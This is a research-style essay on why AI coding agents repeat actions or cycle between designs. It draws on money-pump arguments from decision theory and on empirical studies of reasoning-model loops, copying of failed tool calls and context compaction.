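The agent thinks a lax parser is worse than a change spread over six files, so it prefers B to A. It thinks six changed files are worse than a new library, so it prefers C to B. But it also thinks a new library is worse than a lax parser, so it prefers A to C.

The agent has 100 steps and finishes design A at step 20. Each switch takes 10 steps, so it reaches B at step 30, C at step 40 and A again at step 50. It has used 30 steps to return to the design it already had. If it carries on, it will make five more switches and run out of steps with C, which it likes less than the A it had at step 20.

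Fixed weights would make this cycle impossible. Suppose the agent gave each fault a fixed penalty $p$ and always preferred the design with the smaller penalty. Its three preferences would then require

$$p_{\text{lax}} > p_{\text{files}} > p_{\text{library}} > p_{\text{lax}}$$

and no number is greater than itself. The weight that the agent gives to a fault must therefore depend on which two designs it is comparing.

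People can make such comparisons quite naturally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes Jay, who is choosing between a stimulating job with low pay, a less stimulating one with decent pay, and a dull one with very good pay. He prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because neither rise in pay is large enough to make up for the duller work. But the difference in pay between the first and the third is so large that he prefers the third.

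An agent with cyclic preferences will only go in cycles if those preferences are strong enough to justify the steps needed to switch. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would pay at least some small amount to get it. An agent might prefer B to A enough to take one step to switch, but not ten. If switching took ten steps and the agent took that into account, it would stay with A.

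### What foresight changes

An agent that knows all its options in advance can escape this simple pump by working backwards from the last choice. Suppose it knows that it can switch from A to B, then from B to C, and then from C back to A. It can predict that it would make the last switch, so moving from B to C means ending up with A and fewer steps left. It prefers B to that, so it switches once, to B, and stops. An agent that goes all the way round must be treating each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make, which Gustafsson calls *myopic* choice.

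However, Gustafsson shows that foresight does not make cyclic preferences harmless. His *upfront money pump* can be adapted to the three designs, if we assume that switching is now too cheap to affect the agent's preferences. The agent holds A and gets three offers in turn, and accepting any of them ends the matter:

1. It can spend 5 steps on locking A against further changes.
2. If it declines, it can switch to C for good.
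3. If it declines that too, it can switch to B for good, or keep A.

At the third offer the agent would take B, which it prefers to A. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between C and B, and it would take C. That makes the first offer a choice between C and A with 5 fewer steps. It prefers A to C, so it gives up the 5 steps, although it could have kept A without losing any steps by declining every offer.

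This agent's cyclic preferences left it worse off, but it never changed its design, so its trajectory contains no cycle for a loop detector to find. A run without cycles is therefore only weak evidence that an agent's preferences are coherent.

Gustafsson would object to dropping the exploiter entirely. He argues that getting less than you could have had is not enough to show irrationality, because that standard would count some clearly rational preferences as irrational in certain infinite series of trades. He also says that an agent may pay for something and still end up better off than it started. Neither point applies to an agent that completes a cycle within a budget of 100 steps, because its series of choices is finite and it ends with the design it started with and fewer steps left.

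### Does an agent's past matter to its next choice?

Gustafsson's argument relies on *decision-tree separability*, the premise that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. At step 40, the agent can either keep C with 60 steps left or go back to A with 50. It could once have stopped with A and 80 steps left, but that option is gone. Since it prefers A with 50 steps left to C with 60, it should switch.

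An agent that rejected separability could avoid the pump. For example, it could decide at step 20 to keep A and stick to that decision even when it would rather have B. Philosophers call this resolute choice.

Separability is a claim about which choices are rational, so it can be true even if a model's choices depend on its past. But that dependence affects what we should expect an agent to do. With its full history in context, the agent at step 40 can read about both earlier switches and the reasons for them. Some of that history is relevant even if separability is true, because it is evidence about the future. If A crashed at step 18 when given a certain date, it will crash on that date again.

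The history can also affect the choice without telling the agent anything about its options. The agent may copy A only because the code for A is in its context. Or it may refuse to switch because it has already switched twice, which would protect it from a money pump. So a model might show cyclic preferences when asked about each pair of designs separately, but never complete a cycle in a real run. Another model might rank the designs consistently when asked, but cycle through them in a real run because of the text that builds up in its context.

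Compaction brings an agent closer to satisfying separability. If the summary keeps only the current design, the available options and the number of steps left, the agent has to choose based on what it can still reach. But it can no longer tell that it is going in circles, so cyclic preferences could do more damage.

It is also unclear what it means for a model to prefer one design to another. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options a certain way if one compared them. He likens this to a calculator, which does not store the answer to every sum but can work out each one when needed. On this view, a model can prefer B to A before it has considered either. But if its answer changes with irrelevant details of the context, the model has no single ranking of the two designs, and it may be misleading to say that it prefers one.

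### Other preferences that leave the same trace

Stable cyclic preferences need at least three options, so they cannot explain why an agent moves back and forth between only two. In the original date-parser run, the agent went from A to B and back to A. For stable preferences to explain both switches, the agent would have to prefer B to A and A to B at the same time, which the definition of strict preference rules out. The same argument applies to the alternating calls that OpenHands' detector looks for.

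The agent's preferences may have changed during the run. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes people who plan to save for retirement but, whenever a chance to save is near, prefer to spend the money on a small indulgence. They can rank their options at every moment, but their rankings at different moments contradict each other. An agent would behave similarly if it preferred B whenever it was looking at the code for A, and A whenever it was looking at the code for B.

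Gustafsson's argument doesn't cover this case, because he holds the agent's preferences constant. It is also less clear which preferences we should judge the run by. If the agent had moved from A to B and stayed there, the switch would have been a mistake by its old preferences but not by its new ones. If it returns to A, we don't have to choose between them, because having A at step 10 is better than having A at step 30 whichever design the agent prefers, as long as it values its steps.

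Alternatively, the agent may have *incomplete preferences*, which means that it neither prefers one option to the other nor regards them as equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Kay, who cannot rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month painting course. She still cannot rank them when a seventh day is added to the holiday. If she had regarded the two as equally good, the extra day would have made her prefer the holiday.

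The philosopher John Broome used the biblical story of Abraham, whom God tells to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain, to show how such preferences can lead to a bad sequence of choices. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither outweighs the other. Abraham may then reasonably set out for the mountain, and reasonably turn back when he reaches the foot of it. But turning back is worse than never having set out, because the journey has already damaged Isaac's trust in him.

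The agent with the date parser can do the same. At step 10 it has A and 90 steps left, and at step 30 it has A and 70 steps left. The first is better than the second, but the agent may be unable to rank either of them against B. It can then switch from A to B and later back to A without choosing an option it likes less than the alternative.

In *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, Altner (2021) calls this behaviour "brute shuffling". His example is Paula, who must choose between joining the French resistance and caring for her elderly mother. She decides to join in the morning, changes her mind in the evening, changes it again the next day, and keeps switching until it is too late to do either. Broome holds that a rational person must keep an intention unless they reconsider it or one of a few other exceptions applies. Paula reconsiders every time, so she satisfies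 this requirement. Altner concludes that Broome's theory cannot explain what is wrong with her shuffling.

Philosophers disagree about whether the fault lies in the preferences. Altner accepts that some options may be impossible to rank, and he blames Paula's failure to stick to a decision. Gustafsson argues that incomplete preferences are themselves irrational, but he needs ten assumptions to show this and only six to show that cyclic preferences are irrational. So although shuffling at a loss is a dominated course of action, it is weaker evidence of incoherent preferences than a cycle through three options.

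Gustafsson's argument includes a precaution that would prevent simple shuffling. Suppose the agent has A and is considering B, which it does not prefer to A. If it switches, it may end up with B, which is no better, or back with A and fewer steps left, which is worse. It gains nothing by switching, so it should stay with A. But the precaution protects the agent only against switching and returning. Gustafsson then constructs a more complicated money pump, built from two options and slightly worse versions of them, that works even on agents who take this precaution.

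### When is it right to go back?

An agent may return to an earlier design because it has learned something. The agent with the date parser could have thought of its objection to A, that a parser should be strict, before writing A. But if it could learn only by building B that the change would affect too many files, returning to A was sensible, even though the detour took 20 steps.

In that case the agent is not in an earlier decision position, because it now knows what B would involve, so Jaffray's definition does not apply. It would begin to apply if the agent switched to B again, learned nothing new, and came back.

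Altner proposes that new information should lead you to reconsider a decision only if it would have made a difference when you first decided. He contrasts this rule with Luca Ferrero's, which is to reconsider if you would decide differently today. Ferrero's rule does not stop Paula from shuffling, because she may decide differently every time she thinks about it. The same problem could arise if a harness regularly asked an agent whether its design was still the best one. The agent would have less reason to shuffle if the harness instead asked whether anything had happened that would have changed the original decision.

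An observer would have to apply the rule with some care, because the agent's account of what it has learned may be wrong. An agent that says B affects too many files may have known the number of files all along. The observer can often check this by finding when the information first appeared in the context.

Going back can also be a useful part of exploration. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared people and agents in seven competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning models. The human data consisted of 430 work histories, with a separate entry for each saved version of the code. The agents were Codex and MLEvolve, a program that searches a tree of possible solutions. Both ran on GPT-5.4-mini and had twelve hours per competition.

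Yan and colleagues counted a version as a return if it resembled an earlier version more than it resembled the one immediately before it, and if the work in between was clearly different. Among higher-ranked people, 9.1% of eligible versions were returns, and 78.5% of those returns scored better than the version they went back to. For other people, the figures were 7.2% and 63.9%. Codex returned once in 658 eligible versions, and MLEvolve never returned in 344. At the higher-ranked people's rate, Codex would have returned about 60 times and MLEvolve about 31.

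These agents had the opposite problem from the date-parser agent. They kept doing similar kinds of work instead of returning to approaches they had dropped. When Codex worked on combining several models, for instance, 78% of its edits only changed the weights of the models it already had. If we judged coherence by how rarely someone goes back, these agents would look more coherent than the human experts.

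The comparison has some weaknesses. It includes only ten runs of Codex and three of MLEvolve, and one Codex run accounts for more than half of all Codex's edits. The people worked for weeks, not hours. The figure for MLEvolve may also be misleading, because Yan and colleagues treated each path through its search tree as a separate history. Going back to an old solution and starting a new branch there would therefore not count as a return.

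The human success rate also doesn't prove that the detours were worthwhile. Scores tend to rise as people work, so a later version will often beat an earlier one anyway. But most of the returns were not money-pump cycles, because the person came back to an old approach with a better result.

A third defence is that the agent may value the path itself. Someone who enjoys taxi rides loses nothing by travelling between the three cities, and a user may want an agent to try several designs and report on all of them. More generally, we could describe A at step 50 as "A after trying B and C" and say that the agent prefers this to the A it had at step 20, in which case the cycle would not be a waste.

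But we could excuse any behaviour in this way. Gustafsson replies that we should treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, and he argues that it is irrational to care about sticking to a plan, or avoiding a money pump, for its own sake. That is a strong claim about what people may value. For coding agents, a weaker rule is enough: we should credit an agent with valuing the path only if there is evidence for this besides the path it took, such as a user's request to compare the designs.

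### A same-state test

These defences suggest a test for incoherent preferences. An experimenter should return the agent to the same state with the same information, change only something that should be irrelevant, and see whether its choice changes systematically in a way that leaves it worse off overall.

For the date parser, the experimenter could restore the state at step 14, just before the agent dropped A, including the files, the number of steps left and every relevant fact in the context. The experimenter could then change the order in which the context describes the two designs, or say that a colleague, not the agent, wrote A. Changing which design is in the files would not be a fair test by itself, because keeping a design takes less work than replacing it. The experimenter could remove this difference by preparing both designs in advance, so that choosing either takes a single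 step.

The agent has to make each choice many times, since a single reversal could be due to random sampling. Suppose it chooses design B in 90 of 100 reruns when the context describes design A first, but in only 20 of 100 when B comes first. Then the order is affecting its choice. If it chooses B about half the time in both versions, it may be indifferent between the designs or unable to rank them. Slightly improving one design can help show which.

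| Explanation | Expected result of the reruns |
|---|---|
| Stable cyclic preferences | Clear majorities for B over A, C over B and A over C, with the same information each time |
| Preferences that change with the situation | The majority switches from one design to the other when an irrelevant feature changes |
| Indifference | Mixed choices, but a clear majority for either design after a small improvement to it |
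| Incomplete preferences | Mixed choices that stay mixed after a small improvement to either design |

The last row is the least reliable. An agent that cannot rank two designs may still choose between them by an arbitrary habit, such as always picking the first one listed. Its choices would then look like a firm preference until the experimenter changed the order.

Testing for a cycle among three designs also requires large majorities. If the agent chose at random, each of the three comparisons would still usually produce a narrow majority. Two of the eight possible combinations of winners form a cycle, so an agent with no preferences would appear to have cyclic ones about a quarter of the time.

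Finally, the experimenter must check whether the agent loses anything by changing its choice. An agent that picks A or B depending on their order, and then finishes the job, has made an arbitrary choice but hasn't wasted any steps. The choice becomes self-pumping only if the irrelevant feature keeps changing during a run. This could happen if the harness always described the current design first and the agent always chose the second. The agent would then replace A with B, see B listed first, and replace it with A, wasting steps each time.

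## Are repeated actions the same thing as repeated text?

An agent may also repeat an action without weighing any options, just because the action is already in its context. Language models are known to repeat text. Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to this in 2020, when they showed that models write repetitive prose if decoding sticks to the most probable tokens. In 2022, Xu and colleagues found that each time a sentence recurs in the context, the model becomes more likely to write it again. An agent's tool calls are text too, so the same tendency could explain some of its loops.

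### Loops within a single output

Token-level loops have become a problem again in *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same string of 30 words or word pieces at least 20 times.

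The table gives the results at temperature zero for six of the models (1.5B means 1.5 billion parameters).

| Model | Looping answers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Looping decreased as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at the higher settings. It was more common on harder problems. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest.

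The two OpenThinker3 models are *students* of QwQ-32B, meaning they learned from answers it generated. A student that learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher does. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute the extra loops to errors in what the student learned.

These rates depend on a strict criterion. When the researchers loosened it to a string of length 10 appearing 10 times, QwQ-32B's rate rose from 4% to 49%. They read some of the newly flagged answers and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as answers that repeated an algebraic expression because the solution needed it many times.

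*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation (training on a teacher model's answers). It tested a wider set of models on 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, including long division and logic puzzles. Among the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, however, the share of looping answers fell from 62% at 7B to 50% at 32B, while for Qwen3 it stayed near 30% at 8B, 14B and 32B. Larger models may loop less only in some families.

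Commercial models looped much less on these problems. With reasoning switched on, the rate was 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025. Nearly all of those loops were strings of digits.

### How an error in learning becomes a loop

Pipis and colleagues describe two ways a learning error can produce a loop. In the first, the step that would make progress is hard to learn, while a step that leads back is easy.

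Suppose a student learns from worked solutions. At a certain kind of point, the solutions go back and restate an earlier fact with probability $p$, and take the correct next step with probability $1-p$. Going back looks the same in every problem. The correct next step is one of $n$ steps, each equally common overall, and the student cannot tell which problem calls for which. Pipis and colleagues prove that the student gives the training text the highest probability when it assigns

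$$P(\text{back}) = p, \qquad P(\text{each forward step}) = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

In other words, a student that cannot use the context does best by matching how often each step occurs overall.

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, each forward step has probability $0.7/5 = 0.14$. Greedy decoding takes the single most probable step, so the student goes back, which has probability 0.3, even though the five forward steps add up to 0.7. If going back returns the student to the same point, the probabilities are the same and it goes back again. The teacher gives the whole 0.7 to the correct step and moves forward. Under greedy decoding, the student goes back whenever $n$ is greater than $(1-p)/p$. That threshold is 2.33 here, so three forward steps that the student cannot tell apart are enough.

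When the temperature is raised to 1, the student takes some forward step 70% of the time, which breaks the loop. But only one in five of those steps is correct, because sampling does not fix the learning error.

To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained a small model on walks through a graph with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. The training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. With greedy decoding, the model often shuttled between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, whereas picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the branches were shorter and the right one was easier to learn, the loops almost disappeared.

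The second mechanism doesn't require a hard step. In another experiment, the model was trained on walks that took a random branch at a junction and returned to the start after a wrong one, so it should have given each branch a probability of 0.2. It learned slightly uneven probabilities instead, and it tended to favour the same branch from one visit to the junction to the next. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, so the model kept entering the same one or two branches. It reached the goal in 44% of cases with greedy decoding, compared with about 99% with sampling.

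Copying may explain some of this persistence, but not all of it. The second-ranked option also stayed the same in 60% of pairs of consecutive visits, although greedy decoding had not chosen it and so had not written it into the record at that point. Some of the persistence must therefore come from what the model learned in training.

Copying still makes a loop harder to leave. In real reasoning models, the probability of the top token climbs towards 1 as the loop continues. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the first graph task by making one in a thousand training examples an endless loop. These examples were too few to change how the walks began, but once a walk started to loop, the model became nearly certain to continue the loop.

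One of their real examples shows both a repeated mistake and the effect of a repetitive context. OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count certain eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several more times. When its teacher, QwQ-32B, continued from the first contradiction, it corrected the mistake in all five attempts. Later in the same answer, OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck listing the same sums repeatedly. Given the text up to that point, QwQ-32B also looped in all five greedy continuations. The repetitive text may have caused this, though QwQ-32B may also have learning errors of its own.

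### Repeating a call that has just failed

In an agent, new information arrives between one call and the next. If a call fails, the harness adds the call and its error message to the context, and one would expect the model to try something else. Gumaan measured whether this record makes the failed call less likely. He defines the *corrective gain* as

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi\big(a \mid C \oplus (a, o)\big)$$

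where $a$ is the failed call, $o$ is the error message and $C$ is the context before the attempt. A positive gain means that the record makes a repeat less likely. A gain of −1 means that it makes the call about 2.7 times as likely, since the logarithms are natural ones.

Gumaan tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. The gain was negative for all six, averaging −17.4 for a whole call, or about −1 per token. Three of the models were also tested on repairing short Python programs, where the gain was again close to −1 per token.

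Gumaan compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. Among these four, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. This share overstates how often an agent would write the call, because it leaves out everything else the agent could write. With greedy decoding, the models reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, and two of the six models never did.

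Gumaan made the failing calls himself by altering correct ones, for instance by writing a date in the wrong format. Before the record appeared, greedy decoding never produced any of them. The record therefore caused some models to make a mistake they would not otherwise have made. In a real run, the agent has already written the failing call once, so a repeat is fairly likely even without copying.

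Next, Gumaan separated the effect of the call's text from the effect of learning that it had failed. He replaced the error message with a neutral reply, $o_{\text{neutral}}$, which acknowledged the call without reporting how it went. The two parts are

$$\Delta_{\text{copy}} = \log \pi\big(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_{\text{neutral}})\big) - \log \pi(a \mid C)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{meaning}} = \log \pi\big(a \mid C \oplus (a, o)\big) - \log \pi\big(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_{\text{neutral}})\big)$$

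and they add up to $-G$. In the simulated office, the copying part averaged 14.5, which is 83% of the total. The meaning part averaged 2.8, so the error message made the failed call slightly more likely still. Gumaan suggests that this is because the message names the tool and its arguments again. In program repair, the error message did push the models away from the failed code, but copying had a far larger effect.

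Further tests on two of the models support this explanation. Shortening the error message or adding a hint about the correct call did not measurably change the probability of a repeat. Quoting the failed call inside the message about doubled that probability, and recording the same failure a second time raised it much further.

Copying should also make the correct call more likely, because that call shares most of its text with the failed one. It did, but the correct call gained only 4.3 on the same scale, so the failed call still became more likely relative to the correct one.

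The pattern also appeared when Qwen2.5-0.5B acted freely on 24 tasks. Exact repeats of an earlier failure made up 31% of its failed actions. In one task, it converted 88 kilometres to miles, then tried to save the answer with a call that the harness could not parse. It wrote that call five times, until it ran out of steps. Such loops can also arise without copying. Deleting failed calls from the record made this agent repeat them more often, because greedy decoding produced the same call again from the same context.

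### Does copying fade in larger models?

The copying effect was weaker in the larger models of each family that Gumaan tested, and he did not test any model near the frontier. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested somewhat larger models in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. The models chose among ten coloured buttons that gave different rewards. The researchers wrote a history of random choices into the context and repeated the last choice up to 100 times.

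In 96% of cases, Gemma2 2B chose the button that appeared most often in its context, regardless of that button's rewards. Gemma2 27B did so in only 14% of cases and tended to choose the button with the best reward so far. The larger model still explored too little, but its repeated choices depended on rewards rather than word frequency.

Larger commercial models also repeat failed calls. *DeLoop* found exact repeats in runs of every Gemini model it tested. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash often made the same call again after it failed or returned nothing. When the model planned one step at a time, it repeated a call in 30–45% of tasks on two question-answering benchmarks. Neither study separates copying from other causes of repetition, so Gumaan's 83% can't be applied to these models.

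### Where the two kinds of loop meet and part

| | Token-level loop | Decision-level cycle |
|---|---|---|
| What repeats | A stretch of text | A tool call, an edit or a state of the work |
| What comes between repeats | Only more of the model's own text | At least one observation, and sometimes a compaction |
| What can stop it | Random sampling or the length limit | Random sampling, a new observation, the harness or the step limit |

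Repeated actions and repeated text overlap most when an agent repeats an action exactly. A tool call is a short piece of text, and once it is in the context, a model can copy it as it would copy a sentence. The observation between two calls gives the model a reason to do something else, but that was not enough to stop Gumaan's small models from repeating the call.

New observations can nevertheless break an agent's cycle of actions, and repetition within a single output has no equivalent. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), an agent had to open a mechanical puzzle by moving the puzzle's joints. It sometimes tried several joints in order and later repeated the sequence, which used up its moves. The researchers tested whether errors in the agent's observations were associated with fewer loops. Gumaan reports that degrading the observations raised the agent's success by up to 2.85 times, and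 attributes this gain to fewer loops.

Simple copying is a poor explanation for oscillation when the agent uses new wording each time it switches. When the agent with the date parser returns to design A, it can copy the old code from its context, which might explain why it reproduces A so exactly. But copying doesn't explain why it gives up B, because its stated reason, that the change affects too many files, appears nowhere earlier in the run. If the agent kept switching, its history would contain a pattern of switches, which the model might then continue.

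However, new wording doesn't always mean a new decision. Duan and colleagues grouped the sentences in looping answers by the model's internal state as it wrote them. The answers began to cycle through the same groups before any text repeated word for word. These loops often began when the model had no solution but kept writing sentences that opened with "But" or "Wait". An agent that keeps reconsidering two designs could be in a similar state, even if it never repeats the same text.

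Reversion after a new observation is even less like copying. If a test fails and the agent reverts the edit that caused the failure, the failed test explains the reversion. Copying may contribute to some harmful reversions. In the Django run where the agent repeated its finished fix to a length check, it could have copied its first edit. Copying could explain why the agent made the fix again, but not why the second version omitted the line that stored the collation.

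### What copying implies about preferences

An agent that repeats a call because it is copying is not expressing a preference between outcomes. Gumaan compared records in which the same call was marked as a failure or as a success. For five of his six models, changing the marked outcome shifted the log-probability of a repeat by less than 1, while the presence of the call raised it by 9 or more. The call became more likely after either outcome, though neither gives the agent a good reason to repeat it.

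The preferences in a money pump rank outcomes, such as having design A or design B. A model's tendency to copy whatever is already in its context is a preference only in the broader sense of a disposition to choose. An experimenter can test whether a repeated choice reflects a ranking of outcomes by keeping the text fixed and changing the outcome attached to it. In the button task, Gemma2 2B would mostly keep choosing the frequent button after such a change, while Gemma2 27B would tend to move to one with a higher reward. The same-state test needs this check too, because copying could otherwise look like a preference that changes with the situation.

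Pipis and colleagues call their first mechanism "risk aversion", but it doesn't require any attitude to risk. In the worked example, the student gives a total probability of 0.7 to moving forward and 0.3 to going back, but greedy decoding still goes back every time. Someone inferring the student's preferences from its behaviour would conclude that it prefers going back. An agent caught in such a loop wastes its steps and may fail its task, so its course of action is dominated. The agent is not sequentially incoherent, because conflicting preferences do not cause the loop.

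## Do agents loop because the record of their work has been lost?

Besides copying earlier actions that are in its context, an agent may repeat an action because the record of it is missing. When a harness compacts the history, it can remove the only evidence that the agent has already made a call. The agent may then make the call again for the same reason it made the first one.

Chen and colleagues tested whether compaction causes loops by giving Qwen3-8B the same 300 CodeGym tasks with different limits on the length of its history. With the full history, the loop rate was 29.0%. It rose to 51.0% when the harness summarised any history longer than 8,192 tokens, to 57.3% with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7% with a limit of 2,048.

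With the 4,096-token limit, exact repeats rose from 6.6% to 24.8% of all actions. Other kinds of repetition changed much less, and near-repeats became rarer. Compaction therefore made the agent ask more often for information it had already received, but did not make it more repetitive in general.

The loop rate rose in six of the seven models that Chen and colleagues ran both ways.

| Model | Loop rate with full history | Loop rate with summaries |
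|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |

The Gemini figures understate the effect of compaction because they include many short runs that never triggered it. On the 139 tasks where Gemini 3.1 Pro's run did trigger compaction, the loop rate rose from 33.1% to 61.9%. That comparison may overstate the effect, because a run that loops grows longer and is more likely to trigger compaction.

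### Removing a single record

A summary leaves out parts of the history it replaces, but it is also shorter and worded differently. To isolate the effect of a missing record, Chen and colleagues took 300 histories, each ending just before Qwen3-8B chose its next action, and made two versions of each. One kept the agent's most recent completed call and its result, and the other left them out. The researchers sampled the next action eight times from each version. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was missing.

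This is strong evidence that the agent uses its record. It doesn't show how often compaction causes a repeat, because the harness always keeps the six latest messages and would not have removed this record. A second experiment, closer to real loops, varied what the context contained at 150 points where the agent had looped.

| What the context contained | Samples in which the agent made the call |
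|---|---|
| The history before the agent first made the call | 73.7% |
| The same history and a note that the agent had proposed the call but not run it | 73.9% |
| The same history and a note that also gave the call's result | 29.0% |
| The history up to just after the first call | 4.9% |
| The full history up to the loop | 16.5% |
| The full history without the record of the first call | 53.3% |

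The record's effect was strongest right after the call and weakened as the history grew. The wording of the record mattered little. In a related test, a one-line statement of the call and its result prevented repeats almost as well as the original record.

An agent that repeats a search because its context no longer shows that it already found the answer can have the same preferences both times. Its run may still be a dominated course of action, but the cause is what decision theorists call imperfect recall, not conflicting preferences.

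Chen and colleagues also prove that such an agent has limited room to improve. Suppose a summary is identical whether or not the agent has marked a certain server as visited. The agent then can't tell whether marking it would be new work or a repeat. Let $W$ be the number of actions the agent takes after compaction, leaving out calls that only observe the task or submit an answer. Suppose each of these actions has a probability of at least $\delta$ of being a repeat, given everything the context shows. If the agent makes at most $\varepsilon$ repeats per task on average, then

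$$\mathbb{E}[W] \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

because every action adds at least $\delta$ to the expected number of repeats. With $\delta = 0.2$ and a target of half a repeat per task, the agent can take only 2.5 actions on average after compaction. Unless its context improves, it can loop less only by doing less.

### Why did a visible record make small models repeat more?

In these experiments, a visible record of a completed call made a repeat less likely. Gumaan found that a visible record of a failed call made a repeat more likely (a negative corrective gain), but the two sets of experiments differ in several ways.

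| | Gumaan's experiments | Chen and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| Type of call | Failed, with an error message | Completed, with a result |
| Origin of the call | Gumaan altered a correct call | The agent chose it |
| Measure | Change in the call's log-probability | Share of sampled actions that repeat the call |

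Gumaan's models also became more likely to repeat calls marked as successful, so the type of call explains less than it might seem to. Qwen3-8B did respond to what a call had returned. At points where repeating a call would bring new information, it did so in 51.7% of samples with the record present, compared with 16.5% at the points where it had looped.

Whether the model chose the call itself probably matters more, because that determines how likely it was to make the call in the first place. Gumaan's models almost never wrote the failing calls unprompted, so the record could hardly make them rarer. Before Qwen3-8B had run its call, it would have made that call in 73.7% of samples, so the record could lower that figure a lot. This would also explain why Qwen2.5-0.5B, when it chose its own calls, repeated failed calls more often after Gumaan deleted them from the record.

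The measures also differ in what they can detect. If the probability of a call rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand, its log-probability rises by 13.8, but a sample of eight actions will probably not include it. Model size may explain part of the remaining difference, since copying was weaker in the larger models that Gumaan tested.

### Loops with the record still in view

With the 4,096-token limit, 25.2% of Qwen3-8B's runs repeated at least one call whose record was still in the context verbatim. Another 32.1% repeated only calls that the harness had already summarised. The 25.2% is close to the 29.0% loop rate with the full history, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the loops added by compaction come from summarised calls. Lost records can explain this increase, but not the loops that occur with the full history.

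One agent repeats its latest call only 3.3% of the time but loops in 29.0% of runs, because each run gives it many chances to repeat a call. If the chance of a repeat were 3.3% at each of 11 independent steps, about 31% of runs would contain at least one. This is only a rough comparison, because real repeats cluster and can involve any earlier call.

If lost records cause the extra loops, a summary that lists past actions should prevent them. Chen and colleagues tried three such summaries. Qwen3-8B looped in 57.3% of runs with an ordinary summary, 52.0% with a trace of every executed call, 54.0% with warnings about past actions and 62.7% with a ledger of actions it had tried. Each of the last three figures comes from a single pass over 300 tasks, so a difference of a few points means little, but all three are far above 29.0%.

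This is hard to reconcile with the finding that a one-line record works almost as well as the original. One possible explanation is that the lists are unreliable. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items into the context of Anthropic's compaction service and told it that the only later questions would be whether a given item had been in the set. After compaction, the answers were close to random guesses, and a control experiment showed that compaction had lost the information. A Bloom filter, a data structure designed for such questions, made far fewer errors at the same size.

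An agent checking whether it has already made a call faces the same kind of question, although in CodeGym it has to remember perhaps a dozen calls, not 15,000 items. The other possibility is that the list is correct but the model fails to use it, as it sometimes fails to use its full history.

### Losing one's place

An agent might also keep the facts it needs but lose track of where it is in the task. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in AppWorld, where an agent can usually recover a lost fact by querying the simulated apps again. The paper compares summaries with *truncation*, which keeps the latest steps word for word and discards the older ones.

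On 147 tasks, an agent using the open model MiniMax-M3 did as well with truncation as with summaries, or slightly better, at limits of about 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. Summaries were clearly better only at about 2,000 tokens, where the agent solved 72.8% of tasks with them and 42.2% with truncation. If missing facts were the main problem, truncation should have done worse at every limit.

Min and colleagues suggest that the latest steps, in their original order, show the agent what it has finished, what it can do next and whether it should stop. A summary can keep the facts but make this information less clear. Suppose an agent has to add twelve songs to a playlist and has just added the last one. The original history ends with confirmation that the twelfth song was added. If the summary records only that the agent is adding songs to the playlist, the agent may start adding them again.

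They tested this idea in three ways. First, they took the final decision in compacted runs and sampled the next action ten times from different versions of the history. At the tightest limit, the agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples with the summary, 66.6% with the full history and 77.2% with the truncated history. The summary therefore made the agent less likely to stop when it had finished.

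Next, they measured how much recent steps influenced the agent's choice of its next call. They compared its choices in each shortened context with those it made with the full history, using the total variation distance

$$d(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|$$

where $P(a)$ and $Q(a)$ are the probabilities of call $a$ in the two contexts. A distance of 0 means that the probabilities are the same, and 1 means that the agent never makes the same call in both. After a correction for sampling noise, the distance was 0.149 when the recent steps followed an older summary word for word. It was 0.233 when a new summary had absorbed those steps and 0.289 when the context left them out. Summarising the steps therefore moved the agent's choices about 60% of the way to what they were when the steps were missing.

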